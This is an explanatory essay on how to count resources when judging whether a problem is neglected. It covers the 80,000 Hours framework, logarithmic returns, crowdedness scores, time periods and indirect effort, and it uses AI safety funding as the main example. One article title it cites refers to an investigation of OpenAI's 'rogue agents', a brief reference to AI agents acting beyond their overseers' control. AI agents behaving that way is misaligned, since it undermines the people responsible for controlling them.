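# Counting the Resources Already Devoted to a Problem When Measuring How Neglected It Is

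## What a resource total measures and why it matters

Neglectedness measures how few resources already go to a problem. Charitable funders and career advisers use it, alongside other measures, to decide which problems should get more money and people. Any claim that a problem is neglected depends on a resource total, which is the sum of the money, labour and other inputs that an assessor counts as going to the problem, usually per year.

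Such totals rarely exist ready-made, so an assessor has to put one together from grant lists, staff pages and guesses. This requires a counting rule, which is a stated rule for which spending and people to include. Two assessors can reach very different totals for the same problem in the same year because one counts government research and the other doesn't.

Both of them ultimately want to know marginal value, the good that one more unit of resources, such as a dollar or a year of work, would do. Neglectedness is only a proxy for marginal value. It can mislead even when the resource count is perfect, and a bad count makes it a worse proxy.

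### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Marginal value is hard to estimate in one go. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, therefore splits it into three factors. Scale is how much better the world would become if people solved the whole problem. Solvability, which some writers call tractability, is the fraction of the problem that one would expect to solve by doubling the resources in the total. Neglectedness is the third factor, and in the formula it takes the form of the percentage by which one extra dollar raises the total:

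good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The inner terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The last bracket depends only on the size of the resource total. A grant of $100,000 raises a problem's resources by 10% if the problem gets $1 million a year, but by 0.1% if it gets $100 million a year.

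### Why a small total suggests a good opportunity

The third factor matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so those who come later can do less good with the same money. Mass immunisation of children is among the most effective ways to improve health in poor countries, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so 80,000 Hours considers it unlikely to be a top choice for a new donor.

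How fast do returns diminish? 80,000 Hours thinks that progress most likely grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling of the total buys the same amount of progress. If R is the resource total and a is a constant, then

progress = a · ln R, and the progress from one more dollar = a ÷ R.

The marginal value of a dollar is thus proportional to 1/R. Suppose doubling the resources devoted to a problem would solve 1% of it. If the problem gets $10 million a year, an extra $100,000 solves about 0.014% of it. If it gets $100 million a year, the same $100,000 solves about 0.0014%. An assessor who finds only $10 million when the true figure is $100 million will therefore think the problem is ten times as promising as it is, if the estimates of scale and solvability stay the same.

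In *Areas of endeavour*, an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt explains where the logarithm might come from. He considers a research field with many separate problems, some taking a week and some a century, with difficulties spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten. He assumes that harder problems are no more valuable on average, that no single discovery dwarfs the rest, and that people solve the easiest problems first. About as many problems take around 100 units of work as take around 10, so the harder batch takes ten times as much work and yields the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in resources is therefore enough to solve one more batch.

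The result roughly holds under other assumptions about how people choose what to work on. It holds if they always pick the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost, and it more or less holds if they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them in parallel. Cotton-Barratt ran some small models of the second case. In a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling total investment from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, close to the predicted 2. So in a field that is running out of problems, miscounting resources distorts the estimated marginal return less than the 1/R relation implies.

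Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can also fail near the beginning of a field. This matters because the problems people call neglected are often in young fields. The 1/R relation is a reasonable default for someone who knows little about a problem, but they should be ready to drop it as they learn more.

### Does neglectedness get too much weight?

Critics of the framework object partly to its algebra. They argue that if the percentages cancel, neglectedness adds no information about the world beyond what marginal value already contains. This seems to me the weakest part of their case.

 

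When a quantity is too hard to estimate directly, people commonly split it into parts they can estimate. For example, they estimate the size of a crowd from the area of a public square and the number of people in one corner of it.

Their other arguments are stronger. Returns diminish at different speeds. A vast problem such as building sound global institutions can absorb far more work before the easy parts run out than eliminating one parasitic disease can, so additional work on two problems with equal totals may differ greatly in value. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, argues that people count resources because they are easier to measure, but that turning the count into the value of the marginal dollar requires the scale and shape of the returns curve, which is difficult to get. Some problems also yield benefits only when the work is finished. A half-developed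 vaccine protects no one, so the last million dollars spent on it may be worth at least as much as the first.

A field may also be empty because people who tried it found nothing worth doing. If people choose their problems sensibly, heavy investment in a problem is a sign that the work is worthwhile. Entrepreneurs, for example, don't usually treat heavy investment in an industry as a reason to stay out of it. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good proxy only when other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. A typical bad reason is that they place little value on those who would benefit, and the guide gives future generations as an example.

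The best reply is that neglectedness is easy to estimate. Estimating marginal value directly requires knowing what the next dollar will achieve, and 80,000 Hours points out that this is extremely hard to know in political advocacy, in original research, and in any field where nobody has studied the interventions. A rough count of money and staff is possible in all of them. The guide's scoring tables also allow for a millionfold difference in resources between the most and least crowded problems, compared with a ten-thousandfold difference in solvability, so even a crude count can separate problems that are far apart.

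That reply works for a first sorting of problems, but it gives little help to a funder who must choose between two problems with similar totals. The critics are right that, for this choice, a few days studying what the money would do will be more useful than a better count. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, still prefers causes that get less attention, all else equal, but its *Strategic cause selection* reports that over the last decade the organisation came to place significantly more weight on importance, its word for scale, than on the other factors.

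### The crowdedness score

Because totals differ by such large factors, 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, in which two points stand for a factor of ten. Its table of crowdedness scores amounts to two formulas:

score = 22 − 2 · log₁₀(dollars per year)

score = 12 − 2 · log₁₀(full-time staff)

A high crowdedness score means that few resources go to the problem, despite the name. A problem that receives $100 million a year scores 22 − (2 × 8) = 6, where 8 is the base-10 logarithm of the dollar amount. A problem with 1,000 full-time staff scores 12 − (2 × 3) = 6, where 3 is the logarithm of the number of staff. The two scores match because the table equates one full-time worker with $100,000 a year.

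When money and staff give different scores, the assessor takes the lower one, since that is where most of the resources are. (The guide's example mistakenly gives a score of 4 to a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff, since its table scores $10 billion at 2.) Taken literally, the 1/R relation would make a problem with no resources infinitely promising. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search has shown otherwise. This assumption caps the score at 10 in most cases.

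If a resource total is off by a factor of two, the score changes by only 0.6, but a tenfold error changes it by 2. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in ranking one problem above another only when their summed scores on all three factors differ by 4 or more, and it regards a gap of 3 or less as a close call. A tenfold error in one problem's total can therefore turn a confident ranking into a close call by reducing a gap of 4 to 2.

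AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, shows how much a neglectedness score can change in a few years. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) forecast spending of $10.5 million for 2017, which scores 8.0. The main donors in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $566 million in 2025, which scores 4.5. If scale and solvability had stayed the same, an extra dollar in 2025 would have done about a fiftieth as much good as in 2017. But the 2017 forecast includes safety researchers at companies, whereas the 2025 figure covers only grantmakers and probably counts some grants twice. Counting company staff in both years would probably make the growth look even larger.

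### What an assessor has to decide

Almost everyone counts philanthropic grants made specifically for AI safety. There is less agreement about safety teams inside AI companies and academic work in adjacent fields. The company teams work on the problem, but they are expensive. AI Impacts noted that when several researchers left nonprofits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, spending rose significantly while the effect on output may have been smaller. In academia, many computer scientists study how to verify that a program behaves as its designer intended, usually for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. AI Impacts left them out because their relevance and their budgets were both hard to assess.

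Government programmes are easy to overlook when the source is a list of donors. Manifund's main table excludes AI Forge, a US government programme that pays for university research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also excludes computing power worth $250 million that the chipmaker Nvidia has promised to British safety and security research over five years. Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able, is the hardest to count. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably earns money for its developer and may also make the model safer. If companies spent $100 billion a year on capabilities research, an assessor who credited 1% of it to safety would add $1 billion to the total, more than all the donors in Manifund's table gave in 2025.

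An assessor would have to find another $5.1 billion a year to lower the 2025 score by two more points. A missing foundation that gives $10 million barely changes the score, so most of the effort in settling such disputes should go into the large and doubtful categories.

The decisions come in a natural order, since each one narrows those after it:

1. Which problem the total covers, and which year or years. The definition has to match the one behind the estimate of scale.
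2. Whether to count only direct effort, by people who are deliberately trying to solve the problem, or also indirect effort, which helps although it has another purpose.
3. Which donors, governments, companies and universities to include.
4. Whether to record money when a funder promises it or when the funder pays it out, and how to avoid counting a grant twice when it passes through two organisations.
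5. Whether to give every dollar and every person the same weight, or to weight them by relevance and quality.
6. How to express money, labour, computing power and attention in one unit.
7. Which other problems to compare, and how to count their resources by the same rule.

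## Deciding which problem and which period the total covers

"AI risk" is too vague a description of a problem to count resources for. It can mean only existential risk from misaligned systems, which is the danger that AI systems with goals nobody intended will kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. A wider definition covers all catastrophic AI risk, including terrorists using AI to design a bioweapon. The widest covers all AI harms. Fortune (2026) mentioned a few of these, including communities' worries that data centres will raise their electricity costs and lawsuits alleging that chatbots made mental health crises worse.

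Each definition has its own resource total. A researcher who looks for signs of deception in a model counts toward all three. A team that stops chatbots from helping with bioweapons counts toward the totals for catastrophic risk and for all harms. A lawyer who sues over a chatbot's advice counts only toward the total for all harms.

### Matching the resources to the scale

The estimate of scale has to define the problem in the same way as the total. 80,000 Hours tells assessors to judge scale and neglectedness as a pair, because the ratio of the two is what ultimately matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that $300 million a year goes to misalignment, $1 billion to all catastrophic AI risk and $10 billion to all AI harms. An assessor who compares the scale of all catastrophic risk with the $300 million makes the problem look 3.3 times as promising as it is, which adds about one point to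 the crowdedness score. An assessor who compares the scale of misalignment alone with the $10 billion makes it look one thirty-third as promising as it is, which takes off about three points. A sceptic who cites all government spending on AI regulation as proof that misalignment isn't neglected makes this second mistake.

Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones even when the assessor matches scale and resources correctly. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is an unusually promising part of global health. The advantage comes from picking a promising part. If a problem is divided into ten equal parts, each has a tenth of the scale and a tenth of the money, so the ratio stays the same. But suppose a problem gets $100 million a year, and one part accounts for 30% of the harm and gets only $5 million. That part has six times as much harm per dollar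 as the whole problem, and the remainder has about three quarters as much.

It is fine to look for a promising part of a problem, but misleading to compare that part with the whole of another problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing just by redefining it. Rather than comparing "deceptive AI systems" with "climate change", it would be fairer to compare the most promising part of AI risk with the most promising part of climate risk.

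### Counting by solution

An assessor who keeps narrowing a problem eventually gets to particular solutions. In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Linsefors (2023) thinks it is better to count the people or dollars going to a particular solution from the start, since a crowded problem can contain good solutions that hardly anyone pursues. Mass immunisation, which 80,000 Hours uses to illustrate crowdedness, is itself a solution. If charities instead spent the same money on worse ways of fighting disease, disease would still be a crowded problem, but immunisation would be an excellent thing to fund.

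She also gives the example of nuclear war. She writes that people spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction goes to softening the effects, for instance by finding foods that don't depend on sunlight. A donor who looked only at the total for the problem could miss how little goes to softening the effects.

Linsefors admits that her proposal has drawbacks. The neglectedness of a solution no longer matches the scale and solvability of the problem as neatly. Solutions are also harder to list than problems, because there are more of them and nobody can list those not yet thought of. One of her own examples shows how easily a count by solution can go wrong. She wrote that only a few organisations work on preserving rainforests, and a commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy gets as much money as natural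 solutions.

Another commenter, who works in biotech, described a startup that builds sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to a chosen target. The startup has almost no competitors among makers of aptamer sensors, but a great many among companies that sell tests for the same substances. Similarly, if bednets already protect a village from malaria, a charity that sprays the houses may add little, even if nobody else is spraying. The count of resources devoted to a solution should therefore include those devoted to its close substitutes. The same commenter warned that if a problem is crowded, a solution nobody pursues is more likely to have been avoided for a good reason.

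The commenters disagreed about how much a donor could gain by looking for neglected solutions. One argued that the choice of problem matters most, because giving cash to the global poor does about 100 times as much direct good as spending in rich countries, and bednets do over 1,000 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, then, most of the gain comes from choosing to help the poor at all. Another replied that health interventions can themselves differ about a hundredfold in how much good they do.

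Someone planning a career over ten or twenty years should probably count resources by problem, since the best solution is likely to change in that time. A funder with a grant to make this year will learn more from counting them by solution.

### Purpose and effect

The assessor also has to decide who counts as working on the problem. A purpose test counts people who are deliberately trying to solve it, while an effect test counts any work that helps to solve it, whatever the worker intended. 80,000 Hours usually scores only direct effort, which amounts to a purpose test.

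A researcher who studies whether hiring software treats men and women equally passes both tests if the problem is all AI harms. If the problem is existential risk from misaligned systems, she fails the purpose test, but part of her work could pass the effect test because a method for finding hidden gender bias in a model might also reveal other hidden tendencies.

It is more difficult to decide whether to count a robustness researcher who makes the vision systems of cars harder to fool. His purpose is to prevent crashes, though some of his methods may help keep much more powerful systems under control. Suppose he moves to an AI safety nonprofit and continues the same experiments. Under the purpose test, the total rises by one person, although the world has no more robustness research than before. If AI safety becomes fashionable and hundreds of academics redescribe their existing work as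 safety research, the total will again grow without any change in the research being done.

Someone still training for the field, by contrast, passes the purpose test but may have no effect yet. If the total covers the next ten years, it should include the research they go on to do. Counting their training as current research would overstate this year's work, so it is better to list trainees separately.

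The purpose test is much easier to apply, since grant descriptions and job advertisements usually include an aim. The effect test comes closer to what a funder wants to know, but it requires a judgement about every project, and almost any machine learning research helps safety a little. For a simple count, the best compromise is to use the project's stated aim and ignore workers' private motives, since a safety engineer who took the job for the salary still does safety work.

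### This year's spending, past work and future work

Most published totals cover a single year, but the argument for diminishing returns often applies to a longer period. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considers risks with a deadline. For example, safety researchers need a solution by the time an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe arrives. He applies the logarithmic rule to all the work done before the deadline, so the marginal value of a dollar today is proportional to 1/x, where x includes both past work and future work up to the deadline.

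Expected growth therefore makes a problem less neglected today. If annual spending starts at S and grows at a rate g for n years, then

future total = S · ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) ÷ g.

A problem that gets $1 billion a year for ten years receives $10 billion. If spending starts at $1 billion and grows 25% a year, the problem receives about $33 billion. If we ignore past work, an extra dollar today is worth less than a third as much in the second case, and the crowdedness score is about one point lower.

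The amount of past work also depends on how fast spending has grown. Cotton-Barratt shows that if spending has long grown at a steady rate f and is now R a year, the total spent so far, including this year, is R ÷ (1 − 1/(1 + f)). That is 21 years' worth of current spending at 5% growth, and five years' worth at 25%. The table compares two problems that each get $1 billion this year. Spending on each has always grown at the rate shown and will keep growing at that rate until a deadline at the end of ten years.

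| Period counted | Grows 5% a year | Grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| This year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| All earlier years | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| Ten years from now on, this year included | $12.6 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Everything before the deadline | $32.6 billion | $37.3 billion |

The two problems look equally neglected if we count only this year's spending. The fast-growing one looks five times more neglected than the other if we count only past work, but less than half as neglected if we count only future work. Over the whole period, they look almost equally neglected.

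The right period depends on how extra work does good. Some problems have no deadline, and other people will probably solve them eventually, so an extra dollar helps by bringing the solution forward. If a field spends $1 billion in the year it succeeds, an extra $1 million would bring success forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. Cotton-Barratt finds that in this case, if funding grows steadily and others don't respond to the extra money, the growth rate has little effect on how much good an extra dollar does, because faster growth brings the solution sooner but shrinks the time that each extra dollar saves. This year's spending is then a good enough measure of neglectedness.

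Work can also attract more work, because its results draw in researchers and donors. If 1% more work to date therefore leaves the cumulative total 1% higher from then on, past work is the right thing to count.

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt tried both assumptions on a choice within AI safety between preparing for advanced AI that arrives within 20 years and preparing for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median estimates were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, and that work on it today was 1.5 times as relevant. But the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total before the deadline. Extra work on the early scenario was therefore about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3). When he assumed instead that work attracts proportionally more work, he used the ratio of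 past work, which had a median of 3. The result was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on the late scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable. The estimates behind the factor of ten ran from 1.4 to 30, so neither result is precise, but changing the period reversed the ranking.

The deadline case seems to fit AI risk better, so an assessor should include future resources, even though that means forecasting them. 80,000 Hours has no general method for doing this and suggests considering whether resources are growing or shrinking as well as their current level.

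### How much philanthropy might arrive

Forecasts of funding for AI safety depend heavily on wealth from AI companies. Their founders and early staff have become very rich, and some of them intend to give much of their money away. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, adds up three pools of this wealth. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI was worth about $220 billion in May 2026. The seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which comes to about $90 billion, and Ransohoff puts the employees' charitable funds at about $60 billion. Spending 10% of this $370 billion a year would come to $37 billion annually. If valuations double and the rate is 15%, annual spending approaches or passes $100 billion.

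Those figures cover every cause the donors might support. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model published in July, estimates how much of the money could reach AI safety narrowly defined. He starts with a lower figure for gross assets, $310.7 billion, mainly because he assumes a much smaller employee pool, which he then leaves out of the main result. He reduces the other two pools to account for how much of their stock the owners can sell, how much they pay out each year, what share of that goes to AI safety, and how much the field can use well.

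In the base case, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays roughly flat until 2035. Chuzeville estimates that the field could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion in 2028 because it lacks people and organisations. Between 2028 and 2032, about $34 billion would become available, but $20 billion of it would have to be held for later, leaving about $14 billion for work in that period. The field could spend a full year's funding for the first time in 2033.

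Whether the total should include the $20 billion waiting to be spent depends on when dangerous AI systems arrive. If they arrive at the end of 2032, the money comes too late and shouldn't be counted. If they arrive at the end of 2035, the field will have spent at least $35 billion from 2028 onwards, about twenty times what it would have spent at Chuzeville's 2025 rate. So a donor who expects dangerous systems before 2028 should regard AI safety as far more neglected than a donor who expects them in 2035, even though today's spending is the same for both.

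Chuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast. Its result depends on two stakes in two AI companies, and a one-percentage-point change in the founders' share of Anthropic shifts annual safety funding by about $326 million. The value of those stakes moves quickly. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $350 billion in January, and Ransohoff used $900 billion in May. Another such rise would give the founders more money than Chuzeville assumed, and the money could arrive before 2028 if they can sell their shares sooner than the model allows.

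It could also shrink. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI valuations would cut both pools at once, possibly when outside scrutiny of AI companies mattered most. The same article quotes a projection of about $40 billion a year from Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, but traces the figure to Ransohoff's essay, so it shouldn't count as independent support.

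The share that goes to AI safety is the hardest filter to check. Chuzeville estimates that about 4.7% of the Anthropic founders' pool reaches AI safety each year, compared with 1.4% of the OpenAI Foundation's. The foundation divides its grants among health, what it calls AI resilience, and other areas. If it gave safety half of what Chuzeville assumes, the annual figure would fall by $1.6 billion. His figure for 2025 funding is also low, at $0.22 billion, which is less than half the total in Manifund's table. Measured against Manifund's total, 2028 funding would be 12 times larger instead of 31 times. The model leaves out spending by governments and company safety teams.

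### Neglect as a difference in values

In *Neglectedness and impact* (80,000 Hours, 2014), Paul Christiano measures neglect without counting resources. He argues that if someone cares about an outcome K times more than society does, they should expect spending on it to do about K times as much good, by their own values, as spending on other things.

Suppose society invests in each good until the last dollar brings the same return everywhere. If society values K units of some outcome as much as one basket of ordinary goods, the two must cost the same. Someone who cares K times more about that outcome values a single unit as much as a whole basket, so for the price of one basket they can buy K units, each worth a basket to them. A person who cares ten times more than average about animal suffering should therefore expect about ten times the usual return from reducing it.

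This avoids the choice of period, but someone still has to estimate how much society cares. Christiano suggests looking at the trade-offs people make in simple cases. For example, if a disaster would destroy $1 billion of property and kill a thousand people, one can add the property loss to what society normally pays to save a thousand lives, and use the sum as the amount society ought to be willing to spend to prevent the disaster.

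The argument applies only to opportunities that society is almost willing to fund, because a project that nobody has seriously considered could be arbitrarily bad. K should compare the donor with the marginal investor, the person who cares least about the cause but still finds it worth funding. This weakens the case for AI safety as a neglected cause. K is close to one if most of the field's existing donors share the donor's values, even if the donor cares a hundred times more about future generations than the average voter does.

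Oesterheld compares Christiano's idea with two other definitions of neglectedness, one based on the resource total and the other on the promise of the interventions that more resources would make possible. He argues that only this promise matters in itself, so a difference in values and a resource total are both proxies for it. This seems right, and it means an assessor can settle disputes about scope and period by choosing the total that best predicts what the next grant will achieve.

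### When a problem is too neglected

By that standard, a total close to zero can be a bad sign. Saulius Šimčikas studied obscure animal welfare problems, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents that people feed to pet snakes. Almost nobody worked on them, which he first took to be an advantage. *A cause can be too neglected* (Šimčikas, 2020) explains why he changed his mind. Whoever starts on such a problem has to build up the knowledge from scratch, found an organisation of beginners, and persuade supporters to care about something they have never heard of. By contrast, a donor who wants to fund a suicide hotline can give to one that already exists.

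When work on a problem has set-up costs, the returns to spending rise before they fall. If starting on any new problem costs $500,000, a donor who splits $2 million equally among four problems covers only the set-up costs. Putting it all into one problem would leave $1.5 million to spend on solving it.

A commenter objected that the framework already covers this, because a small increase in resources would solve very little of the problem, which would make its solvability low. Šimčikas agreed, but replied that people who use the framework casually don't make this correction. The commenter also sensibly proposed scoring a problem for an investment of the size the donor plans to make. A problem may then score poorly for a $100,000 grant but well for a $5 million one.

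Šimčikas regards set-up costs as a minor argument against new causes, since trying one also shows whether it is promising. Some expertise also carries over. Animal advocates already know how to lobby legislators, though their campaigns against well-known brands wouldn't work on baitfish suppliers, which have no public image to protect. Šimčikas quotes an interview in which the philosopher William MacAskill said that people working on AI had already built the infrastructure they needed. MacAskill gave this as one reason to favour AI over war between great powers, a problem he thought might be just as important.

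## When indirect effort can be left out

A problem with a tiny resource total may still get a lot of help from people working on something else. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where only a handful of research institutes try to prevent the causes of physical ageing rather than treat symptoms such as cancer and strokes. But biomedical research as a whole gets far more money, and many parts of it answer related questions or produce methods that ageing researchers can use. 80,000 Hours thinks that most progress on preventing ageing probably comes from this indirect effort, even if it isn't well targeted.

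Indirect effort is hard to measure, and it is even harder to judge how useful each part of it is. 80,000 Hours usually avoids both tasks by counting only direct effort. It allows for indirect effort under solvability instead, by asking what fraction of the remaining problem a doubling of direct effort would solve. Ageing, for example, gets a high crowdedness score because few resources go to it directly. But biomedical researchers have probably tried many of the promising approaches already, so doubling the small direct effort wouldn't achieve much. Ageing therefore gets a low solvability score, which should offset its high crowdedness score.

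Alternatively, the assessor can weight indirect effort by how well it is aimed at the problem, add it to the total, and judge solvability by imagining that the larger total doubles. 80,000 Hours expects roughly the same answer either way, as long as the assessor uses the same measure of effort for both neglectedness and solvability.

Both methods need a precise definition of solvability. 80,000 Hours used to score solvability qualitatively, and *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* records its switch to estimating the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. Under a qualitative score, an assessor could rate ageing as "fairly hard" without asking how much of the work others had already done.

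### Testing the rule with algebra

Let D be the direct effort on a problem in dollars per year, and I the indirect effort. Let w be the weight of indirect effort, so that if w is 0.01, a dollar of it helps as much as one cent of direct effort. Effective effort is then

E = D + wI.

If progress is k · ln E, where k is a constant, the true marginal value of a direct dollar is k/E.

An assessor who counts only direct effort gets there by another route. Doubling direct effort raises effective effort from E to E + D, which solves k · ln(1 + D/E) of the problem. The doubling costs D dollars, so the estimated value of each dollar is

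(k/D) · ln(1 + D/E).

The ratio of this estimate to the true value is ln(1 + x) ÷ x, where x is D/E, the share of effective effort that is direct. This ratio is close to 1 when x is close to zero, and falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, when all the effort is direct. The direct-only method therefore always gives between 69% and 100% of the true value.

The method is most accurate when it leaves out the most effort, because the estimate is an average over a whole doubling, and the last dollar of a doubling does less good than the first. If direct effort is only a small part of the total, doubling it hardly changes the total, so the last dollar does nearly as much good as the first. If all the effort is direct, the average falls 31% short of the true value. But it falls equally short for every problem that gets no indirect effort, so comparisons among those problems are unaffected. The method most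 distorts comparisons between a problem whose effort is almost entirely indirect and one that gets no indirect effort, by a factor of 1.44, or 0.3 points.

Suppose, with invented figures, that $100 million a year goes to research on the causes of ageing, and $90 billion goes to other biomedical research that is 1% as useful per dollar. The weighted indirect effort, wI, is then $900 million, and the total effective effort, E, is $1 billion. Suppose also that doubling all of this effort would solve 1% of the problem. Doubling the direct effort alone would raise E to $1.1 billion and solve about 0.14% of the problem. The direct-only method gives 95% of the true value of an extra dollar.

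The table shows the scores in this case. Two rows use the same measure of effort for both factors, and the other two mix measures.

| Effort in the total | Effort that doubles | Crowdedness score | Solvability score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only, $100 million | Direct only | 6 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Direct and weighted indirect, $1 billion | Both | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Direct only, $100 million | Both | 6 | 4 | 10 |
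| Direct and weighted indirect, $1 billion | Direct only | 4 | 2.3 | 6.3 |

The two consistent methods differ by only 0.3 points, so 80,000 Hours is right that they give roughly the same answer. The sum of 10 comes from leaving out indirect effort without lowering solvability. An assessor who does this assumes that doubling the $100 million would solve k · ln 2 of the problem, and so overstates the value of an extra dollar about 6.9 times, or by 1.7 points. The sum of 6.3 comes from the opposite mistake, penalising the problem twice for the same biomedical research, which makes an extra dollar look about a tenth as valuable as it is.

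### Lowering solvability by the right amount

It is easy to forget to lower solvability. 80,000 Hours' guide first defines solvability in terms of doubling "the resources dedicated to solving this problem", and only later in terms of doubling direct effort. A biologist who hears the first definition may well imagine twice as much research of every kind.

Leaving out indirect effort overstates the value of an extra dollar by a factor of 0.69 · E/D, where E is total effort and D is direct effort. If half the effort is direct, the factor is 1.4, which is small enough to ignore in a rough ranking. If only a hundredth is direct, the factor is 69, or 3.7 points on the scale 80,000 Hours uses. That is almost the whole gap it requires before ranking one problem above another with reasonable confidence.

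An assessor can therefore ignore indirect effort completely when at least half of the effective effort is direct. When the direct share is much smaller, they have to lower solvability, and it isn't obvious by how much. The formula uses the ratio D/E, so they would have to estimate wI, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

An assessor doesn't need to estimate indirect effort when there is evidence about what extra direct work achieves. For example, a charity may hand out bednets while governments build hospitals and drain swamps. A study of how many deaths an additional $1 million of bednets prevents already reflects the effects of that government work. 80,000 Hours can use this kind of evidence to score solvability in global health. For problems that need new techniques, it usually relies on judgement calls, ideally from a survey of experts, and it regards solvability as typically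 the hardest of the three factors to score.

The rule is easiest to apply in established fields with good data, and hardest in young research fields, the ones people most often call neglected. In a young field it is probably better to write down a rough figure for weighted indirect effort and use it for both factors. The figure may be badly wrong, but other people can see and dispute it, whereas they can't easily tell whether a solvability score of 3 already includes a deduction for work in neighbouring fields.

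### Substitutes

The formula E = D + wI assumes that direct and indirect effort are substitutes, so more of one can make up for less of the other at a constant rate. This assumption is plausible when both produce the same kind of thing.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, a provider trains a language model to behave safely, and firms that build products on it train it further with their own private data. The paper's economic model combines the two investments into one "effective" number of training examples, and each firm's accident costs depend on that number. If the provider's examples already cover most of what could go wrong in a hospital, the hospital gains little by collecting more. A donor who wanted to pay for the hospital's examples should therefore count the provider's as well.

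Indirect progress can also lower the value of more direct work on AI safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator who wants more safety research can take the computing power for it from customers or from capability research. Gan finds that if much safety progress happens indirectly, without computing power set aside for it, extra computing power for safety achieves relatively little. Slowing capability research then looks better, because it gives indirect progress more time before each new level of capability arrives. In that case, a donor who ignored indirect progress would overestimate the value of extra computing power for safety.

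### Complements

Direct and indirect effort can also be complements, which means that each makes the other more productive. A simple formula for this is

E = D^a · I^(1−a),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much depends on direct effort. Economists call it a Cobb–Douglas function and traditionally use it to describe how labour and capital together produce goods. With progress still equal to k · ln E, the marginal value of a direct dollar is

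ka/D.

The result doesn't depend on indirect effort. More of it still brings more progress, but it doesn't make the problem any less neglected. This is because indirect effort makes an extra direct dollar more productive but also moves the field further along the curve of diminishing returns, and these two effects cancel exactly.

In this case an assessor who adds indirect effort to the total makes a serious mistake. Suppose a is 0.5, direct effort is $100 million, and weighted indirect effort is $900 million. The assessor values an extra dollar at k ÷ $1 billion, but its true value is 0.5k ÷ $100 million, five times as much. The direct-only method is much more accurate. Doubling D solves ka · ln 2, or ka · ln 2 ÷ D per dollar, which is 69% of the true value however large the indirect effort is. This is a strong argument for 80,000 Hours' rule, since an assessor who can judge what doubling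 direct effort would achieve doesn't need to know whether the two kinds of effort are substitutes or complements.

*When causes multiply* (D_M_x, 2018) applies the Cobb–Douglas function to the choice between problems. One example is how institutions make decisions. Better forecasting methods are worth nothing if officials refuse to use them, and willing officials can't do much without good methods. Making officials more open to evidence, perhaps as part of a general reform of the civil service, is indirect effort for someone who wants better forecasting methods. A large reform doesn't use up the opportunities for forecasting researchers.

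D_M_x also shows that a funder who controls spending on two complements should divide the money in proportion to their exponents, which are a and 1 − a here. If 1% more spending on methods improves decisions ten times as much as 1% more spending on willingness, then methods should get ten times as much money. These effects can change as spending changes, so the split is only a guide to the next grant.

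In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman argued that changing the willingness of national governments seems much harder than improving the methods. He also doubted that complements matter much between whole problems, because a donor can rarely change a global total by a large percentage. Cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe from 10% to 9% would be an enormous achievement, but it would raise the value of saving lives with bednets by only a fraction of a percent, since civilisation would be slightly more likely to survive long enough to benefit. This is a good objection to funding one problem for the sake of another, but it doesn't apply to indirect effort that already exists, which can affect the value of a direct dollar whether or not the donor can add to it.

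Indirect effort can complement direct effort so strongly that it makes a problem more promising. Suppose E = 2DI ÷ (D + I), a formula in which the scarcer input matters more. The marginal value of a direct dollar is then (k/D) · I ÷ (D + I). If direct effort is $100 million, raising indirect effort from $100 million to $900 million increases this value by 80%, from 0.5k/D to 0.9k/D. An assessor who treated the extra $800 million as crowding would wrongly conclude that the problem had become less promising.

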